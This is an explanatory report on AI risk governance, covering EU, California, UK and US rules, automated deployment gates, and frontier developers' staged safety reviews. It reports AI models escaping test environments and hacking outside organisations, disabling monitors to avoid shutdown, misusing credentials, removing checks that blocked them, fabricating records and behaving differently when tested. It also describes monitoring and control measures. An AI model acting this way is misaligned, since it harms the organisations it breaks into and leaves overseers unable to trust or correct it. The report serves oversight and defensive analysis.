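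The Code's chapter on safety and security covers more stages of development than the high-risk rules. Companies that sign it carry out a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market, and run lighter tests at earlier "trigger points". A trigger point might be a certain amount of training compute, a stage of development, a date or wider access to the model. Each company chooses its own trigger points but must describe and justify them in a written framework. This is a workable compromise because development schedules vary, from months of training to weekly updates.

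Signatories also agree to proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. A developer framework from November 2025, hosted by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows one way to do this. The developer compares its test results with tiers of risk, checks whether its safeguards match the measured risk and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. Independent external assessment "may inform" the decision, so the wording lets the developer decide without it.

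The Code comes close to distinguishing an owner from an executor. Signatories allocate four kinds of responsibility across the company: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. Oversight might go to a board committee, and assurance to an internal audit chief. The company still chooses who fills these roles and how much risk it accepts.

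### California's SB 53 and internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to devise their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The paper reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

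Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and that covers internal governance and the use of outside assessors. Catastrophic risk broadly means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A decision to deploy a model, or to use it extensively inside the company, requires a review of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The developer must also publish a report before or when it deploys a new model.

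Unlike the EU's high-risk rules, SB 53 requires a large developer to assess catastrophic risk from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets round the company's oversight. The developer must send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that nobody within the companies is named in the public record as responsible for this task.

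Because the summary is quarterly, staff could use a model for almost three months before the state received anything about it, and the law does not require the state's approval before they start. Serious incidents must be reported within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model that escaped from a test and damaged only a database might not qualify on that ground.

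SB 53 lets developers choose the test methods, the risk thresholds and the meaning of "extensively", but they must follow the frameworks they publish. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This is a real gain over a voluntary framework because a company's promises become legally binding, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little. It is much harder to violate "we test as appropriate" than "the safety team reruns all tests after every model update". Much of the law's value for establishing when checks run and who carries them out depends on how much detail California requires, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the choices the state still has to make.

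### One control divided among three kinds of company

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a voluntary catalogue covering 18 domains, from auditing to device management. It assigns work by a company's position in the supply chain. A model provider trains and distributes models, an orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects models to data and tools, and an application provider builds the product that people use.

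The control on risk-based assessment, A&A-03, illustrates the method. It calls for independent audits that follow a risk-based plan and respond to significant changes or emerging risks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), all three kinds of provider start from the same steps:

- List the risks, such as data breaches, bias and attacks on the model, and rank them by likelihood and impact.
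- Set how often to assess each system according to its risk.
- Plan extra assessments after events such as a new model deployment, a change in regulation or a security incident.
- Record the methods, the findings and the corrections.

The model provider focuses on the risks of developing a model, including training data quality, bias and robustness. Under another control, A&A-02, each company's assessments cover the components, processes and data it is responsible for.

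When the model provider for Alder's bank chatbot releases a new version, its assessors might examine the training data and try to make the model fail. The platform company would examine how its service passes documents to the model and who can add them. Alder, as the application provider, would examine what a customer can get the finished chatbot to reveal. If a leak occurred, each company could at least show which part it had assessed.

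The folder of customer records could still go unchecked. The guidelines list a new model deployment as a significant change but do not mention new documents, so Alder could decide that a folder does not count. The platform company might regard the folder's contents as Alder's responsibility. The catalogue also gives less company-specific advice than its size suggests. In A&A-03, the advice specific to model providers is little more than a sentence, and in A&A-02, the model provider's section repeats the shared advice.

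Still, the matrix is firmer than the NIST framework because it calls for assessments at least once a year, by assessors independent of the teams that develop and operate the system. When the assessors find a fault, control A&A-06 requires the company to name the people who will fix it, set deadlines, escalate delays and test the repair. These audit controls do not give the assessors power to hold a release in the meantime.

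### RAND's table of controls by stage

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, security guidance from a US research organisation, sorts controls by stage instead of by company. It lists 15 families of control and marks whether each is present in a system's design, development, deployment and operation.

Eleven of the 15 families have a mark at all four stages. They include access control, data governance, logging, and the family for evaluation, red-teaming and safety testing. Of the 60 cells in the table, 54 have a mark. The exceptions are the informative part:

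| Control family | Stages marked |
|---|---|
| Output monitoring and safety checks | Development, deployment, operation |
| Secure deployment processes | Development, deployment, operation |
| Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection | Deployment, operation |
| Decommissioning and lifecycle documentation | Design, operation |

The table shows that safety testing is never finished, rather than done once before launch. But the mark for safety testing under "develop" could mean one test or a test every night. The table also doesn't link any control to an event, a person or a consequence, so Alder and Birch could tick the same cells.

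RAND intended the repetition, because a safeguard such as access control works differently on training data than on a product in use. With a separate table for each stage, RAND can give more specific advice and rank controls by how much risk they could reduce, based on lists of known threats. It offers this ranking as a starting point, since an organisation's own threats may differ. RAND's diagram of an AI system also places internal uses, such as research support, under operation. A developer that followed this would start runtime monitoring as soon as its own staff began to use a model, earlier than a firm that equates operation with public release.

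### The US practices for training and evaluation

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published guidance for the stage that the AI Act excludes. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites.

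The agencies first define the events that call for a response. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The definition of a control incident does not require harm to anyone outside the company, so it covers many more escapes than the loss-of-control category in SB 53. It excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads.

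Under the practices, the organisation assesses the risk before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and the work starts only if senior leadership is satisfied. During the run, monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. Operators can also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal an agent outside its permitted area. According to the National Law Review, the organisation should automatically shut down the affected activity after an incident and pause similar agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the shutdown policy should cover a monitor that fails or that someone tampers with. Otherwise, an agent could avoid being shut down by disabling its monitor.

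Before a restart, the organisation confirms that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It also checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face break-in. It then records the decision to restart and the remaining risk. Leadership has to be satisfied before a restart, as it does before the initial start, so the same people control both decisions.

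Of the official texts in this section, this one specifies most fully when a check runs during training, what triggers it and who can stop the work, but it leaves important choices to the company. The agencies do not define how much risk leadership should accept, and they list severity scores for incidents as future work. One risk assessment can cover several runs, so a company could approve a whole series based on the first. The practices call for independent external auditors to assess the company's controls and monitoring, but not to approve a run. They also do not call for separating the leaders who judge the risk from those who want the model finished.

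Companies can also ignore the guidance, although that may become costly. The National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the document is addressed to developers and overlooks the organisations their agents break into. The executive says four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. The practices do recommend that developers notify affected parties and share timelines with them. But according to the article, Australia's government learned of one OpenAI breach only after 84 days, which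 suggests that a recommendation to notify is not much use to victims without a deadline.

### Britain's statement and the White House commitment

Four days before the US agencies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took a more cautious position. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, particularly as risks now appear during development itself, but it assigns no check to that stage. AISI plans to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. A UK minister announced on the same day that the government would amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces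 Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The amendment would add a legal duty after an incident without requiring a check beforehand.

A voluntary commitment between the White House and leading AI companies names responsible parties instead of stages. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, each company sets up internal controls, empowers an internal team to check that they work, and hires an external auditor to evaluate both. An independent board committee oversees the team and reads the auditor's reports. The companies choose their own auditors, and the four commitments do not specify which training runs or releases need a check. Cato, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke its public promise.

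### Whether fixed duties go stale

The objection that fixed steps become outdated applies to laws as well as to the NIST framework. Cato warns that rules set in advance may be too prescriptive and harm innovation. Ziosi and colleagues, who are more favourable to regulation, acknowledge that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but add that delay can leave society exposed to serious risks.

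The AI Act gives this objection some support. Its duties for high-risk systems focus on when a system is sold or first used, but two years after the Act was adopted, some of the most serious incidents occurred during training and testing.

These texts provide for updates to their rules. The European Commission can add uses to the list of stand-alone high-risk systems without a new law, and from 2027 California's technology department is due to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year. But updates can be slow. The Commission proposed the package that contained the AI Act amendment on 19 November 2025, and the amendment took effect more than eight months later. For high-risk systems, it mainly postponed duties. Voluntary guidance is faster to update. The US agencies published their practices within months of the incidents that prompted them, though companies don't have to follow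 these practices.

It is better to tie a duty to an event. "Test again when the model, its tools or its documents change" works for firms that update once a year or every day, and it stays valid when the tests improve. The same holds for "do not restart after an escape until the monitors work". A duty to run a particular set of test questions would become outdated much faster, because developers can train on the questions and new models acquire abilities the questions do not cover.

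Event-based rules depend on someone recognising the event. People can agree fairly easily that an agent has left its test environment, provided that a monitor detects it. It takes more judgement to decide whether a new folder of documents is a "significant change" under the AI Controls Matrix, or whether a revised model is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. The company that would have to pay for the new test usually makes that judgement first. Legislators could narrow this discretion by listing changes that always count, such as a new model version, a new data source or access to a new tool, and letting firms add to the list but not remove from it.

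## Automated checks written into the pipeline

A rule such as "test again when the documents change" depends on someone noticing the change. A program can detect it by comparing the current version of a file with the last version tested. If a program also runs the test, nobody has to remember to run it, and a team that wants to skip it has to alter the pipeline, which leaves a trace. Each run also produces a dated record of the test and its result, so auditors have less evidence to collect by hand.

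Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) argue in *Audit-as-code* that a periodic review soon describes a version that is no longer in use. They propose turning governance requirements into release conditions that a program rechecks after each change.

### From a code change to a deployment gate

Continuous integration is a practice from ordinary software development. Developers keep their code in a shared store that records every version. When one of them submits a change, a server builds the software with that change and runs a set of tests. If a test fails, the server blocks the change until somebody fixes it. If the tests pass, the server can then prepare that version for release. The deployment gate is the last check before a version reaches users.

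*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) specifies possible inputs and outputs for such a gate, which is a blocking check. The pipeline sends the gate a list of measurements, along with the model's identity, the time and who made the change. The gate returns a decision to pass, block or throttle the version, with the measurement, threshold and rule behind that decision.

A gate can apply an organisation's safety rules only if someone has written them in a form that software can evaluate, a practice called policy as code. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation stores its rules separately from the product's code and gives them to a program called a policy engine. The engine reads the facts of a case, applies the rules and returns an answer such as allow, warn or deny.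 In one example, a company wants a label on every server it rents so that it can track costs. The rule checks the list of planned servers and reports any without a label.

A rule for a chatbot could work the same way, denying a release if the last safety test used a different version of the documents. But the engine only compares the values it receives. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the engine does not create those values and cannot determine whether a change meets a requirement written in prose. Someone still has to design the tests that produce the values.

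### Governance-as-Code and the rebuilt index

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) applies this method to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, translating them into 43 criteria that a program can mark as passed or failed. Fifteen are checked before deployment, 14 at the deployment gate and 14 at runtime. Each run produces a record that names the relevant article of the Act.

| Point in the pipeline | Module | Criteria | What it checks |
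|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Data lineage | 7 | Where data and documents came from, and which versions are in use |
| Before deployment | Risk registry | 8 | Whether the system has changed since its last assessment |
| Deployment gate | Robustness testing | 9 | Whether the system withstands attempts to manipulate it |
| Deployment gate | Output monitoring | 5 | Whether answers vary with the user's demographic group, among other things |
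| Runtime | Oversight hooks | 7 | Whether people review the right actions in time |
| Runtime | Audit logging | 7 | Whether records are complete and protected from tampering |

The data criteria account for what each company can know. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model cannot document that model's training data, so the program only checks that the model developer's summary of the data exists and is machine-readable. The bank must still document its own training data and the documents its chatbot uses.

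Paul and Nandy's main example is a firm's high-risk chatbot that gives credit advice. Before it answers, it looks up passages in an index of the firm's documents. The firm assesses the chatbot at launch. Three weeks later, the firm rebuilds the index with updated documents, and the chatbot then includes invented information in 9% of its answers to specialist questions, up from 4%. Nothing triggers a new assessment, because the Act requires one only after a "substantial modification" and the model itself has not changed.

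Criterion RR-2 in the risk registry is meant to catch changes to the chatbot's document collection. When the firm assesses the chatbot, the pipeline stores a hash of the collection, a short code computed from its contents. Changing a single word produces a different hash. RR-2 compares the stored hash with the current one, and a mismatch triggers a reassessment even if the model hasn't changed. The registry also responds to edited prompt templates, new adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour), shifts in the system's outputs over 24 hours, and new abilities that appear in monthly tests.

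The response depends on the level of the signal:

- **Tier 1:** software repeats the robustness tests within four hours.
- **Tier 2:** people also review the risk assessment within 48 hours.
- **Tier 3:** the firm carries out a full reassessment under the Act. This level is for newly discovered abilities.

Paul and Nandy do not assign a rebuilt index to any of these levels, so a firm has to decide whether a rebuild needs human review.

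RR-2 can detect the rebuild while the errors go unnoticed, because the robustness tests mostly try to manipulate or deceive the chatbot, for example with hidden instructions. The chatbot could pass these tests while giving more wrong answers about loans. To catch them, the firm would also need to rerun a fixed set of factual questions. RR-2 can block a rebuild only if new documents go through the same pipeline as new code. If staff upload documents straight to the live index, RR-2 runs only after the index has changed, and customers may use the faulty index for hours before the tests finish.

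### Changes that nobody declared

RR-2 works because someone listed the document collection as an input to watch. To avoid the expense of rerunning every check after every change, many pipelines reuse an earlier result if none of the inputs listed for a step has changed. If the list omits an input, the pipeline can present an outdated result as current. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) measured how complete such lists are in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*.

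Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 recorded changes from 714 public pipelines that use Data Version Control, a tool for tracking data and models. Under the tool's rule, the pipelines could reuse 83.4% of step results. But in 3.3% of changes, they would have reused a result even though relevant code or settings had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. The researchers examined 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed a missing input in 36. In 14, the change had plausibly altered the result. Steps that evaluate a model were the most likely to be out of date, and their results are the evidence for a release decision.

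One of the pipelines estimates home values for the property assessor in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024, someone changed a line in the script that measures how uniform and fair the valuations are. The pipeline did not list that script as an input, so its standard command would have reused the old figures. The maintainers added the scripts to the list in August 2024. The replay found outdated results in 83 of the 264 changes before then, and in none of the next 141.

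Mukhopadhyay and Nalla reduced the problem from 3.3% of changes to 0.4% by having software work out which code files each step uses. The share of steps that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Many public pipelines are course or personal projects, so the rates at companies may differ. The study still qualifies the claim that nobody can forget an automated check, because somebody has to remember to list every input.

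Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also built a release gate and tested it against nine faults and manipulations, such as a model team approving its own test results. A simple gate, resembling common practice, that releases a version whenever all scheduled checks pass stopped only one. A stricter gate stopped eight by also checking who signed each result, which version it covered and whether it had expired. It missed the ninth, an undeclared input, as did every other gate they tried.

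### Three modes of human oversight

Some systems act too fast for a person to approve every step. Paul and Nandy's oversight module therefore assigns each kind of action to one of three modes:

- **Synchronous:** the system waits for a person's approval. This mode is for actions that nobody can reverse.
- **Asynchronous:** the system acts, and a person reviews the action within a set time. This mode is for reversible actions of moderate risk.
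- **Statistical:** the system acts on its own, and people review a sample.

The module also compares the queue of cases with the reviewers' capacity. This is sensible because an overloaded reviewer may approve cases without reading them.

In statistical mode, the sample has to be large enough to detect a given drop in quality with a given confidence. Paul and Nandy examined a chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day, of which staff reviewed 50. By their criterion of detecting a 5% deviation at 95% confidence, 50 was far too few.

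The right sample size depends on whether "detect" means estimating the share of bad answers or finding at least one. By a standard formula, estimating the share to within five percentage points takes a sample of about 370. If 5% of all answers are bad, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of including at least one bad answer. Someone has to choose between these aims before software can calculate the sample size.

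### How the software compared with a manual audit

Paul and Nandy tested their framework on two systems in business use. One was the advisory chatbot with 12,000 queries a day, which searched 84,000 documents. The other wrote 3,500 marketing items a day and was subject to lighter requirements under the Act. For comparison, a team of legal and engineering experts audited each system by hand.

The software found all eight problems the auditors had confirmed in the chatbot and all four in the marketing system. In the chatbot, three index rebuilds over six weeks had raised the rate of invented information from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. RR-2 caught the first rebuild. The chatbot's developers had never tested it against attacks, and 8% of 200 attack prompts drew out advice it was supposed to refuse. The marketing system's safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text but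 let through 34% of claims designed to be technically true but misleading.

Auditing the chatbot took 72 hours by hand and 18 with the software, a reduction of 75%. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures the software had flagged, so it mainly replaced the work of collecting evidence. Paul and Nandy report no similar reduction for the marketing system. They also do not count the time needed to write the rules and test questions, which could be considerable for a firm starting from nothing. The full set of pre-release checks adds about 45 minutes to the chatbot's pipeline.

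Paul and Nandy acknowledge that two systems are a small sample and that others may read the Act differently. The perfect match with the auditors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it cannot reveal problems that both the software and the auditors missed, and the paper does not report whether the rules were final before the auditors delivered their findings. The results support using the software to prepare an audit, but not to replace the auditors.

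Paul and Nandy wrote for firms facing the original August 2026 deadline for the high-risk duties. The postponement leaves time to test such tools on more systems.

### Turning "appropriate" into a number

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. A program cannot test for "appropriate", so someone has to choose a number. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues note in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that the Act gives neither metrics nor acceptable thresholds for robustness.

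Paul and Nandy have the firm declare its threshold and justify it. They calculate the minimum pass rate for robustness tests from three inputs:

minimum pass rate = the higher of (floor) and (documented rate − tolerated drop)

The documented rate is the performance the provider claims in its technical documentation. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a European standard. Suppose a firm documents that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks, and the firm tolerates a drop of three percentage points and uses a floor of 90%. The minimum is then 92%, so the gate would block a new version that resisted 91% of attacks, even though 91% is above the floor. The pipeline records all three inputs and their sources, so an auditor can challenge them.

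Muhammad and colleagues similarly keep thresholds in a file with a version history, so anyone with access can see when someone lowers one. They also let an organisation name failures, such as a leak of personal data, that always block a release, however good the other scores are. They describe their framework as a proof of concept.

A firm that declares its threshold makes the choice visible, but it may still choose badly. In Paul and Nandy's formula, a firm that claims less in its documentation gets an easier test. If the firm in the example had claimed 91% instead of 95%, its minimum would have dropped to the floor of 90%. Customers would then depend on the floor, and a general benchmark may reveal little about credit advice. Paul and Nandy accept that these values currently rest on expert judgement. A firm also has to decide who may change them. If the product team can edit the file, it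 can lower the threshold and release the system, and the record will only show that it did so.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies three decisions that come before choosing the threshold: which metrics to use, how to balance them and how to measure them. The paper discusses an app that claims 99.8% accuracy in detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population. Two more informative measures are the share of melanomas the app catches and the share of flagged patients who have one. Improving one often worsens the other, so someone has to weigh missed cancers against needless referrals.

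The threshold depends on how people will use the app. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that an app that replaces check-ups by dermatologists should outperform dermatologists, while a lower standard may be enough for one that supplements visits to a general practitioner.

The credit chatbot's error rate would similarly count an invented branch address and an invented interest rate as one error each, although the second could cost a customer far more. With 500 test questions, a measured error rate of 5% is also uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so a version could pass a 6% limit even if its true error rate was higher. The firm needs to decide in advance whether only the estimate has to meet the limit or the whole range of uncertainty does.

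The Act's reference to "possible biases" is even harder to turn into a measurement. Paul and Nandy have software send the chatbot the same request many times, changing only details such as the user's age or income. The software then measures eight features of the answers, including how strongly the chatbot words its advice and how much it hedges. The system fails if any feature differs between groups by more than chance would explain. In the advisory chatbot, three of the eight differed by that much.

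Paul and Nandy warn that these features will miss other kinds of bias. A test with few requests can also easily miss a real difference, so a firm could improve its chances of passing by testing less, unless the rule sets a minimum number of requests.

European standards may not settle these choices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to cover procedure, such as how to select and document metrics, and to leave most value judgements to providers. A separate accuracy standard is in preparation, but StandICT.eu describes it on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page as not specific to any sector. DIN, the German standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of work on it on its own page of the same name.

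Tamponi and colleagues propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared collection of tests that providers can contribute to. This would help banks more than a general standard would, because their credit chatbots are likely to make similar mistakes. Someone would still have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

### What a review of 44 studies found

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies on building such checks into AI development and operation. They found 2,590 records in six databases and removed 459 duplicates. After screening titles and abstracts, they assessed 455 full texts and kept 29. They found another 11 studies by following citations and four in the programmes of 2026 conferences and workshops.

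The two reviewers often disagreed about which studies to include. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and 0.28 for full texts. They resolved the conflicts through discussion, but another team using the same criteria might have chosen a noticeably different set. The review is therefore a better guide to which mechanisms exist than to how common each one is.

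Mechanisms written into the pipeline include monitors for changes in data, tamper-evident records of where data and models came from, and gates that block a release if evidence is missing. Some gates apply stricter checks, such as fairness tests and human approval, to riskier systems. Most of the research concerns deployment and monitoring, and little of it covers data labelling. Relatively few studies explain how to assign responsibility to people or fit their decisions into the pipeline.

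Many of the studies present designs or prototypes, and few evaluate them over long periods in production. The low agreement between reviewers probably does not explain this, because the selection favoured studies with more mature evidence. A looser selection would probably have included even more untested designs.

Use in practice also appears limited. Foalem and colleagues examined 399 public software projects that use policy as code and classed about 1% as machine-learning operations and 0.2% as AI research. Private companies may use policy as code more. Nirujan and colleagues cite an analysis of 53,925 public projects, which found that developers adopted simple experiment-tracking tools far more often than tools for monitoring a model after release. The simple tools help developers immediately, while monitoring may require them to rebuild the pipeline.

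Nirujan and colleagues also describe a "policy-to-code gap", in which people interpret the same principle differently and so write different rules for it. In *AAGATE*, Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model to translate regulations into policy code. That could save time, but the model's output would determine what vague terms mean, and a person would still have to check those interpretations.

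Automated checks can produce too many alarms. Nirujan and colleagues report that some teams ignore or switch off monitors whose alerts give little guidance. RR-2 could add to this problem because correcting a typo changes the hash, just as a new lending policy does. A firm that updates its documents every day would need automated tests to filter out harmless changes before the system alerts anyone.

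## Safety reviews that frontier developers run at each stage

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have people review a model before it moves to the next stage. A program can compare an error rate with a limit, but people have to decide whether a model that sometimes works around its restrictions is safe enough for a company's staff to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that covers these reviews.

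### Why developers review a model before it gains wider access

A model's risk depends on what it can do and what it can access. Training makes it more capable, and each step towards release gives it more access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model more access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. A review just before they do so can find a fault while the model still has little access.

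Staff use deserves its own review because developers use existing models to build new ones. According to Transformer, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code. A capable enough model could sabotage that work by altering numbers or hiding inconvenient results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes a similar danger, that a model widely used inside an AI company might manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. If a developer ran a review only before public release, it could be relying on evidence that the model had already corrupted.

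The developer also has the fullest information. It holds the training data, the versions saved during training and the monitoring records, and it employs the people who built the model. Kumari notes that in-house testing lets developers find weaknesses during training and change their safeguards before deployment. This is a good reason for developers to run the tests, but a weaker reason for them to be the only judges of the results, because they can share the information with others. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to share some of it with four outside groups.

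AI risk researchers argued in 2025 that developers can and should start risk work even earlier, before the final training run, because this reduces the burden of doing it. Before the run, a company can decide which harms it is worried about, set its thresholds and design its safeguards. That leaves fewer decisions for after the run, when each extra week of assessment delays a product. Later tests are still necessary because some abilities become apparent only in the trained model.

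Anthropic has adopted some of this approach. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and postponed the start of training by at least six weeks. Before adopting a major new training method, the company also assesses whether the method is safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting model.

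### OpenAI's three stages and four layers

Under its November 2026 arrangement, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research. A model needs one safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment.

Four layers of protection apply across the stages:

- **Alignment** is training that leads a model to behave as its developer intends.
- **Sandboxing** limits what the model can reach.
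- **Blocking safeguards** stop particular actions before they take effect.
- **Monitoring** detects unsafe behaviour so that people or software can respond.

OpenAI relies on these layers to different degrees at different stages. During training, when it is least certain of the model's alignment, it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. For internal deployment, it loosens the isolation because employees can't do much practical work with a model that is cut off from everything. It then has to rely more on alignment and the controls built into the surrounding system.

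In each review, the developer therefore judges whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The developer might keep a model with doubtful alignment in research, inside a strong sandbox, but would need better evidence of its behaviour before connecting it to the company's code. A single standard for all three stages would be too strict for research or too lenient for release.

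The disadvantage is that reviewers have a lot of discretion. They can decide that good monitoring makes up for weaker alignment, and an outsider would find it hard to show they were wrong. A team in a hurry could use the same reasoning to excuse a weakness in almost any layer.

### The evidence behind a review

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes three main kinds of evidence that the company uses to make decisions about training and deployment.

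OpenAI builds fixed tests from known failures. The tests check, for example, whether a model bypasses an explicit refusal, hides an obstacle from the user or takes destructive actions. OpenAI repeats them on each generation of models to see whether an old fault has returned.

It also tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and uses the results when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. It observes models during internal use as well, where real tasks can reveal faults that no test covered, as they did with OpenAI's long-running model in July 2026.

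The third kind of evidence comes from AI agents that audit models. OpenAI gives these agents considerable computing power to search for situations where a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

None of this evidence is sufficient alone. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected models to behave better in a fixed test if they recognised it. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests can help rank models even if their estimates of how often a fault will occur are wrong.

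Observation also misses faults, because staff give a model only certain kinds of work and monitors detect only some misbehaviour. Safeguards that block a model's actions can hide how it would have acted without them. The auditing agents can search for rare failures, but OpenAI describes this work as still maturing. OpenAI's reviewers also can't assume that the evidence they accepted last time will be enough for a more capable model.

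Before external deployment, a review also has to establish whether the model has reached a new level of dangerous capability. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, automated evaluations first indicate whether the model may have reached a new risk tier. The company then considers further evidence, such as attacks by human experts and tests by outside evaluators, and makes an overall judgement. OpenAI treats a single measurement as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better tools or prompts may later bring out more. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

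If OpenAI accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. This record could be useful for later checks. For example, if one of the reasons is that the model has no access to a certain tool, granting that access should trigger a new review.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership decides. The group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, also approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions, but the framework does not describe it as approving each release.

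The November 2026 arrangement keeps the advisory group and the committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But its wording is looser, since the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. A model could therefore move from research to staff use without the group examining the decision. A rule listing the moves that the group must always review would remove the doubt.

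For models sold in the EU, the directors of OpenAI Ireland are also responsible for overseeing systemic risk under the EU's Code of Practice. The leaders who plan training runs work elsewhere in the company.

### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea earlier in development, calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

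A safety case for training has to show that continuing to train the model is safe, even if it is never sold. This is harder in one respect than making the case for a finished product, because the model changes during training. An argument that is sound in the first week may fail by the third because the model has gained an ability the argument assumed it lacked.

The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process that OpenAI proposes:

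1. The training team documents how it will handle alignment, containment and monitoring.
2. Another colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent report.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

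Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to verify them. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected runs. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

The guidelines also make senior leaders responsible for the training runs they lead. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, these leaders' performance reviews should cover the safety case and the response to any incident. Developers should also set up the training process so that they can easily find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, and undo its effects.

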